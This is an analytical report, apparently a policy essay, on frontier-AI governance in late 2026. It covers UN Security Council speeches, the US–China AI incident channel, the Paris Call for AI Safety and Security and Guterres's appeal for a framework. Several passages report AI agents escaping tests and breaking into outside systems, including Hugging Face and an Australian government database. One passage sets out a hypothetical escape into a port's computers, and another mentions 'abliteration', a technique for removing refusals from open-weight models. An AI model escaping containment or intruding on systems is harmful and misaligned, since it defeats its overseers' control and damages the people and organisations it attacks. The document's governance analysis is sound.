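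Bengio rejected the companies' claim that competition traps them. He argued that the race "is not a law of nature" and follows from the companies' choices. He said, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." Any one company could indeed slow down, since nothing forces Anthropic or OpenAI to train its next model on schedule. But his argument is less convincing for the industry as a whole, because if one company stops, the others can carry on. That is why the employees had asked in their letter for common rules and a means of checking them. Bengio's proposals to the Council suggest that he does not expect the companies to solve this among themselves. He wanted licences for frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote systems that are safe by design.

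Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, whose agents had caused the best-known incident, said companies should not build systems unless they can give strong evidence that people can align them, monitor them and keep them safe. This strict standard puts the burden of proof on the developer, as the red-lines campaign had wanted. Its effect depends largely on who judges the evidence, since OpenAI presumably thought its sandboxes were adequate before July. Altman did say that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and he asked for common international standards to measure capabilities and assess risks.

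Dario Amodei said that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", according to the Reuters report in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He suggested that countries start with narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, a way to notify other countries of serious incidents, and systems that let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.

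The ban on biological weapons is a proper red line on use. It would be easy to agree on because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons, with or without AI. That treaty has no inspectors, so Amodei's second proposal would add much more than his first. The second proposal would also be harder to negotiate, because states would have to let others examine models they regard as strategic assets.

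Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the victim among the speakers, drew a different lesson. He thought companies should stop keeping ever more capable systems to themselves, and suggested requiring them to share full records of what their agents do. He saw the greatest danger in unequal access to powerful AI, such as attackers having it when defenders do not, or only a handful of companies and countries having it. He wanted more open-source AI to spread capabilities, and warned against decisions based on science fiction and fear. His proposal to share records is compatible with what Bengio and Amodei asked for, because investigators would need such records. His preference for open-source models is harder to reconcile with thresholds, since nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it.

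### What the permanent members said

*安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency, summarises the speeches of all five permanent members. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged countries to make common rules within the UN and to set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Taken literally, his first point would limit the speed of development, because developers would have to wait if evaluators could not keep up.

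Britain wanted governments to ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and to get better at preventing accidents. This was firmer than its message to the Council a year earlier, which had emphasized "resilience". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, gave equal weight to development and security and called for solidarity and cooperation. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China as calling for shared global governance. That sounds close to the French position, but Beijing can easily ask for governance in general while Washington is certain to block it.

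Russia's representative agreed that people must keep control of AI. However, he said that each state should decide on its own controls, and that any international dialogue must be run by governments and proceed by consensus. Under those conditions, an international limit would need the approval of every country it might restrict, and Russia could block one without using its veto.

Michael Kratsios, again speaking for the United States, said that the rapid progress of frontier AI was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The leaders' Call does not ask for a pause, and a government could support every one of its requests while letting its companies train models at any speed. His second remark does directly oppose the Call, because an institution that sets standards and enables verification, as the Call requests, is what he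 means by global governance.

His tone had softened slightly since New Delhi. He was now warning about where a dialogue might lead, which implies that the dialogue itself is acceptable. That week, the United States and China also reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. But while the administration will talk about danger and share information about accidents, it has still ruled out any outside body with authority over American companies. It does not object to all restrictions. Fortune noted in July that the administration had spent two months restricting frontier systems at home, with few rules or explanations.

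None of the five permanent members named a capability that no model should have. The guests had been more specific, even though two of them run companies that would have to obey the rules. The difference is understandable, because a permanent member that proposes a rule may have to defend it in negotiations and then comply with it, while a chief executive can leave governments to agree on it.

### What a count of speeches can show

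Outside the Security Council, 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate mentioned AI, by the UN's count. Four years earlier, five delegations had mentioned it. The Center on International Cooperation repeats the UN's observation that control, accountability and fair access were prominent subjects.

The rise is striking partly because the comparison starts in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few heads of state had any reason to mention AI. Most of the increase could have happened without any incidents. Comparing 2026 with 2025 would better show the effect of the summer.

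Every mention also counts equally in the figure, whether a president asks for cheaper computing power, wants a ban on self-improving systems, or thinks the UN should leave the subject alone. Mentioning AI is even easier than signing a vague declaration, and governments that oppose limits have as much reason to do it as governments that want them. The count is good evidence that leaders now consider AI important enough to mention in a short speech, but it is almost no evidence of whether they would accept a limit. To learn that, somebody would have to read the 128 speeches and count how many named a limit.

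UN officials went further than most of the governments they serve. Days before the session, the secretary-general, António Guterres, named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, appealed for red lines in September. Sixty organisations called for a temporary moratorium, which is more than any of the leaders behind the Call had requested. These appeals gave some support to governments that want limits, but neither Türk nor the 60 organisations can oblige a state to do anything.

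Guterres addressed the Security Council on AI again on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked countries to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and to work towards a multilateral framework "backed by credible and independent oversight". He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. He also repeated that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons, and that states should urgently start negotiating a binding instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. He had already asked for common baselines and verification in July, while the independent oversight is close to what the leaders' Call had since proposed. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so it will be up to his successor to continue making these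 requests.

### Can middle powers found a norm?

The strongest objection to the Call is that the United States and China, where most frontier models come from, did not sign it. Neither did Britain or France, which also have important AI developers. Even if every signatory complied fully, nearly all frontier development would continue under governments that had not agreed to the Call.

Supporters can answer that a rule does not have to start with the countries it will mainly restrict. In 1958, for example, Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons and no prospect of any, proposed that the UN act to stop them from spreading. The General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961. The United States and the Soviet Union later found such a rule useful and negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

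The existing nuclear powers found the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty useful because it mostly restricted others. It let them keep their weapons, while the other members promised not to acquire any. A frontier AI norm that followed the same path would probably become law when Washington or Beijing saw it as a way to hold back the other or newcomers. That would still be a limit, and perhaps a valuable one, but it might not be what the Call's signatories had in mind, because they want rules that apply to the leaders of the field.

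The signatories can also do more than set a moral example. The European Commission and eight EU members are on the first list, and the EU can set conditions for selling AI to hundreds of millions of people. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines the most advanced chip factories depend on. Proposals to let only certified states import advanced chips, like Belfield's, would need the support of countries like the Netherlands. After the Australian disclosure, governments without a frontier developer can also argue that they should be heard because other countries' tests put their citizens' data at risk, even if they can't enforce their demands.

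But the leaders did not offer to use any of this. They could have pledged to buy models only from companies that admit independent evaluators, or to set up a verification body among themselves and invite others to join. Instead they asked UN member states in general to explore creating an institution. That sends the idea to a forum where the United States opposes it on principle and Russia wants consensus. Including everyone helps legitimacy, but it is an odd choice for a group trying to establish a norm without the great powers, because it hands the next step back to those powers.

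Some of the signatories are still working on the issue. Norway will chair Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, and its minister Torgeir Micaelsen announced in Copenhagen that frontier AI safety would be the main priority. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that ministers from the region also adopted a joint statement on digital sovereignty, because their countries rely too heavily on a few providers for critical infrastructure and services. That dependence makes the rest of the plan harder, since countries that cannot easily do without a company's products are in a weak position to refuse them.

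## The US–China channel for AI incidents

On 25 September 2026, two days after the Security Council debate, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had also agreed that their governments would continue talks on AI, with the next round due by November. The channel does not restrict what either country builds. In November an American minister reported a pledge on military AI that comes closer to a limit, but it is missing from the Chinese account of the meeting.

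### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi first agreed to hold government talks on AI when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to the Chinese government's website, gov.cn. In July, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended a modest exchange of technical best practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and misuse for weapons, rather than anything resembling arms control. The talks would not cover export controls, open-source policy or Chinese access to American models.

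They also wanted each delegation to pair senior officials with technical experts, because an earlier attempt had stalled. Biden administration officials had met a Chinese delegation in Geneva in May 2024. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive", but China-US Focus (2024) reported that it produced no decisions or joint statement.

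The US–China talks in September 2026 were the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office, according to *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). They took place alongside trade negotiations (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. On 20 September, in Manhattan, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of it, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

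For most of that week, the proposal seemed to have made no progress. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the presidents had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that night.

### Two accounts of one agreement

The US and Chinese governments each published their own version of what they agreed, and each version covers AI in three sentences. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026) quotes the American version, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version in English.

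| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

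The two versions agree on substance, but "by" gave the Americans slightly more room than "in" because an earlier exchange would also count. The Korea Times took the phrase to refer to the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November. If that is right, the United States could consider the promise kept without a separate meeting of experts.

The larger difference is the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound "fake", and he has said that all US documents will use "super intelligence" instead. He claimed that Xi had agreed to the new name (Webindia123, *Trump says Xi agreed to his "Super Intelligence" rebranding of AI*, 2026), and the White House repeated the claim (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). But Chinese officials wrote "AI" everywhere the Americans had written "SI". Xi may have said something polite in private,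 but even if he did agree to the name, his government has not adopted it.

The renaming could cause confusion. Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean systems that would far exceed people at nearly everything, which is what the campaigners of October 2025 wanted to prohibit. In American official usage, the term now covers all AI. An American promise to restrict "super intelligence" could therefore refer either to a system that nobody has built yet or to every chatbot on the market.

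### How an incident channel works

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into the computers of a Chinese port. The company has to notice and tell its own government. If officials in Washington decide the incident is serious enough to report, they call a contact in Beijing whom the two sides chose in advance. They explain that the agents are American and that nobody ordered an attack, and pass on whatever Chinese engineers need to shut the agents out. Without that message, the engineers might trace the break-in to the United States and conclude that it was deliberate. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that governments could "easily" misread such incidents as intentional escalation.

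The two governments have published almost no details about the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) leaves unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. As late as 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the original American proposal covered incidents that count as national security threats, but that does not settle whose security counts or who decides. The channel also depends on each country's domestic reporting rules, because a government cannot share information that companies have not given it.

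Some people on the Chinese side wanted to settle these points in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to people involved in the negotiations and set out a possible agenda, which Wallstreetcn republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two governments would first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

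Those terms would set a threshold of a sort, an agreed level of severity above which the only duty would be to send a message. The company in the example could fix its test environment and run the same agents again the next day, and neither government would have promised to stop it. The agreement would help the two countries deal with an accident afterward, and perhaps learn from it, but would leave them free to build the systems that cause accidents.

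A warning also has to be believable. A government that had attacked the port on purpose would have a strong reason to call it an accident, so the other side has little reason to believe a message sent through the channel unless it can check the message or has learned to trust the sender. This is a good argument for the regular contact that Kelly and colleagues recommend. If each side has honestly reported a dozen minor incidents, the other is more likely to believe it about a major one.

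If the US or China honestly reported an AI escape, it would reveal to its rival what its models can do and where its safeguards failed. Agreeing to set up a channel reveals neither, so the first real alert will be much better evidence of how seriously either government takes the danger.

### What the two presidents said in public

The United States and China had each suspected that calls for restraint on AI were a trick to benefit the other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that Trump had dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China win the race, and that Chinese officials and state-backed media had accused Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "fearmongering" to help the United States win it.

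According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Xi told Trump at the summit that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", and said the technology must develop under human control. Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts such statements with his officials' talks with Beijing.

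The contrast is smaller than it looks, because Trump objects to guardrails that slow American companies down, and an incident channel does not do that. The channel also gives no authority to an international body, so it is compatible with the rejection of "a globalist scheme of control" that Michael Kratsios posted after the summit. Xi's position committed him to little as well, since he did not say what human control would require of a Chinese developer.

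### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would have gone beyond reporting accidents, but comparing test methods does not oblige anyone to act on the results.

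It is unclear whether the dialogue formally met. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xiong (2026) reported Xi's call for closer coordination on AI's security risks but did not mention the dialogue or the channel. On 24 November, Abiri (2026) wrote in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. The magazine's caption still described the next round as scheduled for November. Neither government appears to have announced a session, a definition of an incident or a working channel by early December.

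The presidents did reach a different agreement. After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent said on television that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement's scope in three different ways. He first spoke of "any" military decision, then said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The first version would require human involvement when a drone chooses a single target, while the last would let the drone choose alone as long as a person had approved the operation.

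Even the narrowest version is a red line on use, and it is wider than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent described the pledge in an interview, and Xinhua's report has only Xi's general wish that AI "always remains under human control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Until they publish a common text, it is hard to say what would break it. (Another report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), describes a broader agreement on AI safety, but neither Bessent's remarks nor Xinhua's account supports it.)

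Trump meanwhile restated his opposition to global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two sides left their dispute over chips unresolved, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new restrictions to test the truce.

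The chip controls are the only measure in this episode that could stop someone from building a frontier model. The United States enforces them despite the lost sales, so it evidently does not object to limits on AI development when they apply to China.

Experts disagree about how chip export controls affect the talks. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* cites the consultant Paul Triolo, who thinks openly trying to hold China back makes technical talks on safety harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Washington consider loosening the controls in exchange for a pact on AI safety. Both sides would have to give something up, so such a trade would be better evidence of whether they will accept limits on AI than anything they have agreed so far. But it would be difficult to negotiate while both governments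 keep chips out of the AI talks.

### A narrow deal or a broad text?

The channel arguably deserves more weight than a summit declaration because the two governments that agreed to it host most frontier developers. The deal is also more specific than most summit texts. Outsiders can check whether the channel exists and whether officials meet in November, as the governments promised.

The channel doesn't need much goodwill either. Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts, told Brookings (2026) that such dialogue rests on "mutual interest" rather than mutual trust. Neither country wants to mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack. An institution with power over both would require far more trust than they have. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the wider set of working-level and military contacts agreed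 at the summit as an effort to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

The deal, however, leaves out everyone else who could be harmed. A US–China channel would not have warned the Australian government about the OpenAI agent in its database, but the wider sharing of incident reports that the leaders of 20 countries requested in September might have. Either country could also easily drop the arrangement. They held no official talks devoted to AI in the first year and a half of Trump's second term, and the new talks are tied to a trade relationship that could worsen over tariffs or chips.

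The channel could also become a reason to do nothing more, because either president can now answer a demand for limits by pointing to the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander would reply that low ambitions make talks possible, and they may be right, but talks that succeed because they avoid every restriction are little evidence that the participants would accept one.

If the two governments build it, the channel would probably do more to reduce the danger of accidental war than any of the summit declarations. It is much less useful as evidence that governments will accept limits on AI. It does suggest that the Trump administration will make commitments on AI directly with Beijing that it would not make through the UN, so if the United States ever accepts an international limit on frontier models, a bilateral deal may be the most likely route. The military pledge is better evidence of this than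 the channel, and the two presidents could put the pledge in writing when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

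## The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting at the Élysée Palace that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration for both governments and AI companies to sign. The first signatories were six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Twenty-one months earlier, France had hosted a summit whose statement left out catastrophic risk. The Paris Call includes the subject, and developers promise in it to have a way of shutting their models down. But it sets no limit on what a model may do, and none of its promises has a deadline.

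### How France came back to safety

France returned to the subject after a dispute about access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both models offline worldwide. Five days later the G7 leaders, meeting in Evian-les-Bains, had a working lunch with AI executives. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026) lists chief executives from twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

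Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials had recognised the danger of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He wanted Europeans to have access to the models. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could let chosen countries or companies bypass the American restrictions.

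The leaders put little of this in writing. They adopted nine joint statements in Evian, none of them about frontier AI. In a few lines of their statement on economic growth, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's risks and a group of cyber experts to share more information. The main result was a plan for a platform on which "a number of democracies" would set common standards for frontier models. Macron (2026) described it in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* and said ministers would finalise the work in September. Altman had asked at the lunch for something similar, an international forum to establish standards for testing.

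The plan was also aimed at China. POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026) reports that the leaders and executives united around keeping China from winning the AI race, and Macron said frontier models needed better regulation to keep them from authoritarian regimes. French interest in rules in June was therefore largely about who should have the most powerful models, a concern a government can have without wanting to restrict how its allies build them.

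In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) why his government then took AI to the Security Council. He called Hugging Face a Franco-American platform and wrote that versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered a company's systems and tried to send out malicious code under false identities. He thought it naive to assume that governments knew of every incident, and stressed that these had happened after the companies promised to make their models more secure. That is a good argument against relying on company promises, but the meeting in Paris ten days later produced more promises from companies.

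Loupia's *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace* (2026) reported that Macron had devoted a whole defence council, his meeting with ministers and military chiefs, to AI in mid-October. But France still wanted to compete. On 2 December the presidency announced a public-private programme for research on "sovereign" European AI in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026). The same day, it published a second "Paris call", about Europe's industrial leadership. According to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026), the groups aimed to "win the AI race".

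### What the signatories promised

The full text appears in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Its three parts cover a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, responsibility for what happens to the models, and sharing information about incidents. The promises vary a good deal in how much they require.

| Subject | Who promises | What they promise | How they qualify it |
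|---|---|---|---|
| Common framework | Everyone | To establish shared methods for evaluating frontier models and managing risk | It builds on existing frameworks |
| Test results | Everyone | To publish findings in a standard format and create a public repository | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Safety standards | Everyone | To ensure "strict compliance" throughout a model's life, with third-party evaluation | Only standards that national authorities set or recognise |
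| Independent testing | Developers | To support evaluation by qualified outsiders | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers | To have mechanisms for shutting models down, including in training and internal use | Only operations "within their control" |
| Incidents | Everyone | To share information and build early warning systems | They "recognize the value" of better reporting |
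| Whistleblowers | Governments | To offer secure, confidential channels | For concerns about systemic risks, on reasonable grounds |
| Liability | Governments | To "recognize the need" for laws on who answers for large-scale damage | No promise to pass one |

The signatories speak of the "urgency" of "tangible and immediate results", but they set no date for those results and name no next meeting or anyone to check on progress. Like the summit declarations, the Paris Call creates no duties under international law.

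The signatories are much more direct about danger than governments were in Paris in 2025. They want the common framework to focus on misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on risks from "growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". No earlier text from a meeting hosted by France had mentioned any of these risks.

The force of the promise about safety standards, which sounds the strictest, depends on where a company is based. France, Finland and the Netherlands apply the EU's AI Act, so companies there have rules to comply with. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the competent national authority is presumably American, and the American government did not sign. If an authority sets no standards, the promise requires nothing of the company. An authority can also "recognise" standards that the industry wrote for itself.

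The promise on shutdown is the most interesting because the July break-in began during an internal test. Developers in Paris accepted that they need to be able to stop a model while they are still training it or using it only internally.

They did not say when they would use the mechanism. In the Seoul commitments, companies at least promised to stop under a stated condition. The Paris promise is only to put a mechanism in place, so a company could keep that promise without ever using the mechanism.

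The words "within their control" also matter because a company can switch off a model on its own servers but not the copies of an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Several signatories publish such models. The developers acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for altering a downloaded model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They say it is important to address this while preserving the benefits of open models, but they don't say how.

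If the July incident happened again under the Paris Call, OpenAI would already need to have a way to stop its agents, which is useful if its staff notice in time. Outside evaluators might have examined the agents first, if OpenAI had thought it appropriate. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have to tell the Australian government that an agent had got into a government database. The signatories favour sharing "timely information" about serious cyber and control incidents and agreeing on how to classify them, but they agree only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The United States and China had announced a channel for the same purpose in September, so by November this was one of the easier subjects for a firm promise.

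The whistleblower channels may matter more than they seem to. Outsiders learn about internal tests mostly from the companies, as Barrot complained, and an employee with a safe way to report an escape could tell a government what the company had not disclosed. It is also easy to check whether a government has set up a channel.

The Paris Call uses the word "verification" only once, in a list of things on which the participants agree that results are urgent. The word does not appear in the Canadian government's copy, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), perhaps because Ottawa published an earlier draft. The closest either version comes to verification is third-party evaluation, which the developers promise to support only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

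### Who signed and who stayed away

The first six countries were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The other six companies were Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Eight of the ten companies had sent their chief executives to the Evian lunch. Not all ten companies have much at stake, since Black Forest Labs is best known for image generators and Synthesia for video avatars. Four civil society organisations also signed, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero and AI Safety Connect.

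On 10 November the Dutch government named nine countries and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain were new to the list, and Sakana AI was no longer on it. It is unclear whether Sakana had withdrawn or the omission was a mistake.

Britain's signature is a surprise. If the Dutch list is right, this is the first of the main declarations that Britain has signed without the United States, which counts against the view that Britain simply follows the United States. It also makes Britain's stated reasons for refusing the 2025 statement somewhat more credible, since the Paris Call is stronger on both governance and national security. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026), Britain now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. But signing was probably easier than it would have been in September, because an American minister was taking part in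 the discussions.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the meeting, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Attending without signing is consistent with Michael Kratsios's statement to the Security Council in September that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

A week after the Paris meeting, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration, which concerns the protection of sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer or misuse. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the other nine signatories as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The United States was therefore willing to join a multilateral text on protecting AI technology, though it had stayed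 out of the Paris text on how developers should test and control it, while Britain and Japan signed both.

China's absence is weaker evidence of whether governments will accept limits on AI. The Paris Call does not exclude anyone, but it grew partly out of a G7 plan for democracies to set standards together, so China had little reason to endorse it.

Google's absence is harder to explain. It had signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to stop, so it does not refuse firm pledges on principle. In early December it signed the Dumfries House Principles, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes these as ten principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI, which companies negotiated after King Charles invited them to a meeting in Scotland.

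### Does a firmer text cost signatures?

Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the undemanding statement of February 2025, while the more demanding Paris Call began with six countries. This may mean that governments sign readily only when a statement requires nothing of them.

The two numbers are hard to compare because the 2025 summit drew delegations from more than a hundred countries, while the November meeting had about 50 participants, many of them executives and researchers. Even if every government present had signed, the total could not have come near 61. The list is also still open, and it grew by half in a day.

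The September call makes a better comparison, because leaders signed it only seven weeks earlier and it was also about control of frontier AI. Fifteen of the first 20 countries to sign it, including Germany, Spain, Australia and Singapore, were not among the first six to sign in Paris. It seems likelier that many of the 15 were not at the meeting or had not yet got round to signing than that they objected to the Paris Call's firmer promises. Germany and Spain had little reason to object, because they already apply the EU's AI Act, which requires more of developers than the Paris Call does.

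The earlier summits also suggest that firmer texts may lose few signatures overall but lose the most important ones. The ministers' statement at Seoul was more precise than the Bletchley Declaration and attracted 27 countries instead of 28, but China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign it. For a text about frontier models, counting developers would be better than counting countries. By that measure the Paris Call did fairly well, since OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, although Google, Meta and all Chinese companies did not.

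### The missing limit

CeSIA, which helped lead the 2025 red-lines campaign, said the Paris Call was too weak. According to Stanciuc's report, the companies promised shutdown switches and outside testing, "but there are no shared risk limits". AI Safety Connect had joined CeSIA in September in asking governments to restrict recursive self-improvement, but it still signed the Paris Call. The campaigners evidently disagreed about whether to support a text without shared limits.

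CeSIA is right about the text. The Paris Call does not mention thresholds, although the Seoul commitments and the September call, which its signatories cite as groundwork, both do. Two companies could therefore follow the same evaluation method, find the same dangerous ability in their models and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its commitments.

No signatory appears to have replied to CeSIA in public. The likeliest defence is that standards were "the most realistic to agree on", as Victor Riparbelli, the head of Synthesia, had told POLITICO after the Evian lunch. There is also a technical argument for starting with standards. A shared limit is of little use if each company measures risk in its own way, because a model might pass one laboratory's test and fail another's. With a common method and published results, governments could later add a threshold to a system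 that already works.

In June, Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, gave POLITICO a reason to be wary of standards. He said that a company becomes "unassailable" abroad by owning and enforcing them, and that American firms tend to offer to write the standards at home and export them. Mistral still signed the Paris Call. A framework that builds on "existing frameworks" will probably draw heavily on what the big American laboratories already do, so those laboratories would help design the tests others use to judge them.

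The bigger weakness is that the Paris Call sets no deadline. Even the Seoul ministers' promise on thresholds, which they abandoned, had one. CeSIA's criticism will look impatient if the signatories publish comparable test results in 2027, but if they don't, nobody will be able to say when they broke their promise.

### Guterres asks for a framework within a year

Two weeks later, on 24 November, Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to develop a "globally inclusive framework" for managing AI risks within twelve months. He argued that people need international oversight to keep control of the technology.

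He spoke to the Security Council the same day, in a debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. He called for common baselines for frontier systems and a framework with independent oversight, and asked governments to hold the companies to account. Xinhua reports that he described an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and rivalry between states, and said that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility. He also warned that AI-driven falsehoods make peace harder to reach, because parties need to agree on what is real before they can agree on terms.

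Guterres's request overlaps with the Paris Call, whose signatories had just promised a common framework for risk management. The two differ mainly on the deadline and who would be in charge. Under the Paris Call, national authorities oversee the companies, and developers decide when outside testing is appropriate. Guterres wanted every country to take part and the overseers to be independent of those they oversee. That would be much closer to verification, but Washington and Moscow would probably both resist it.

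Guterres proposed building the framework through the UN's Global Dialogue and Scientific Panel. The timetable is tight but possible, since the Dialogue and the next AI summit both meet by the end of June 2027. But governments would have to give the Dialogue or the Panel more authority before either could deliver what he asked for.

By early December no government appears to have publicly accepted the deadline. Trump had in effect given the US answer days before the call, when he restated his opposition to global AI rules. Supporters had little time to respond, and governments can easily ignore a secretary-general who is about to leave office. Guterres's term ends eleven months before the deadline, so someone else will have to ask governments whether they met it.

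## What governments do at home

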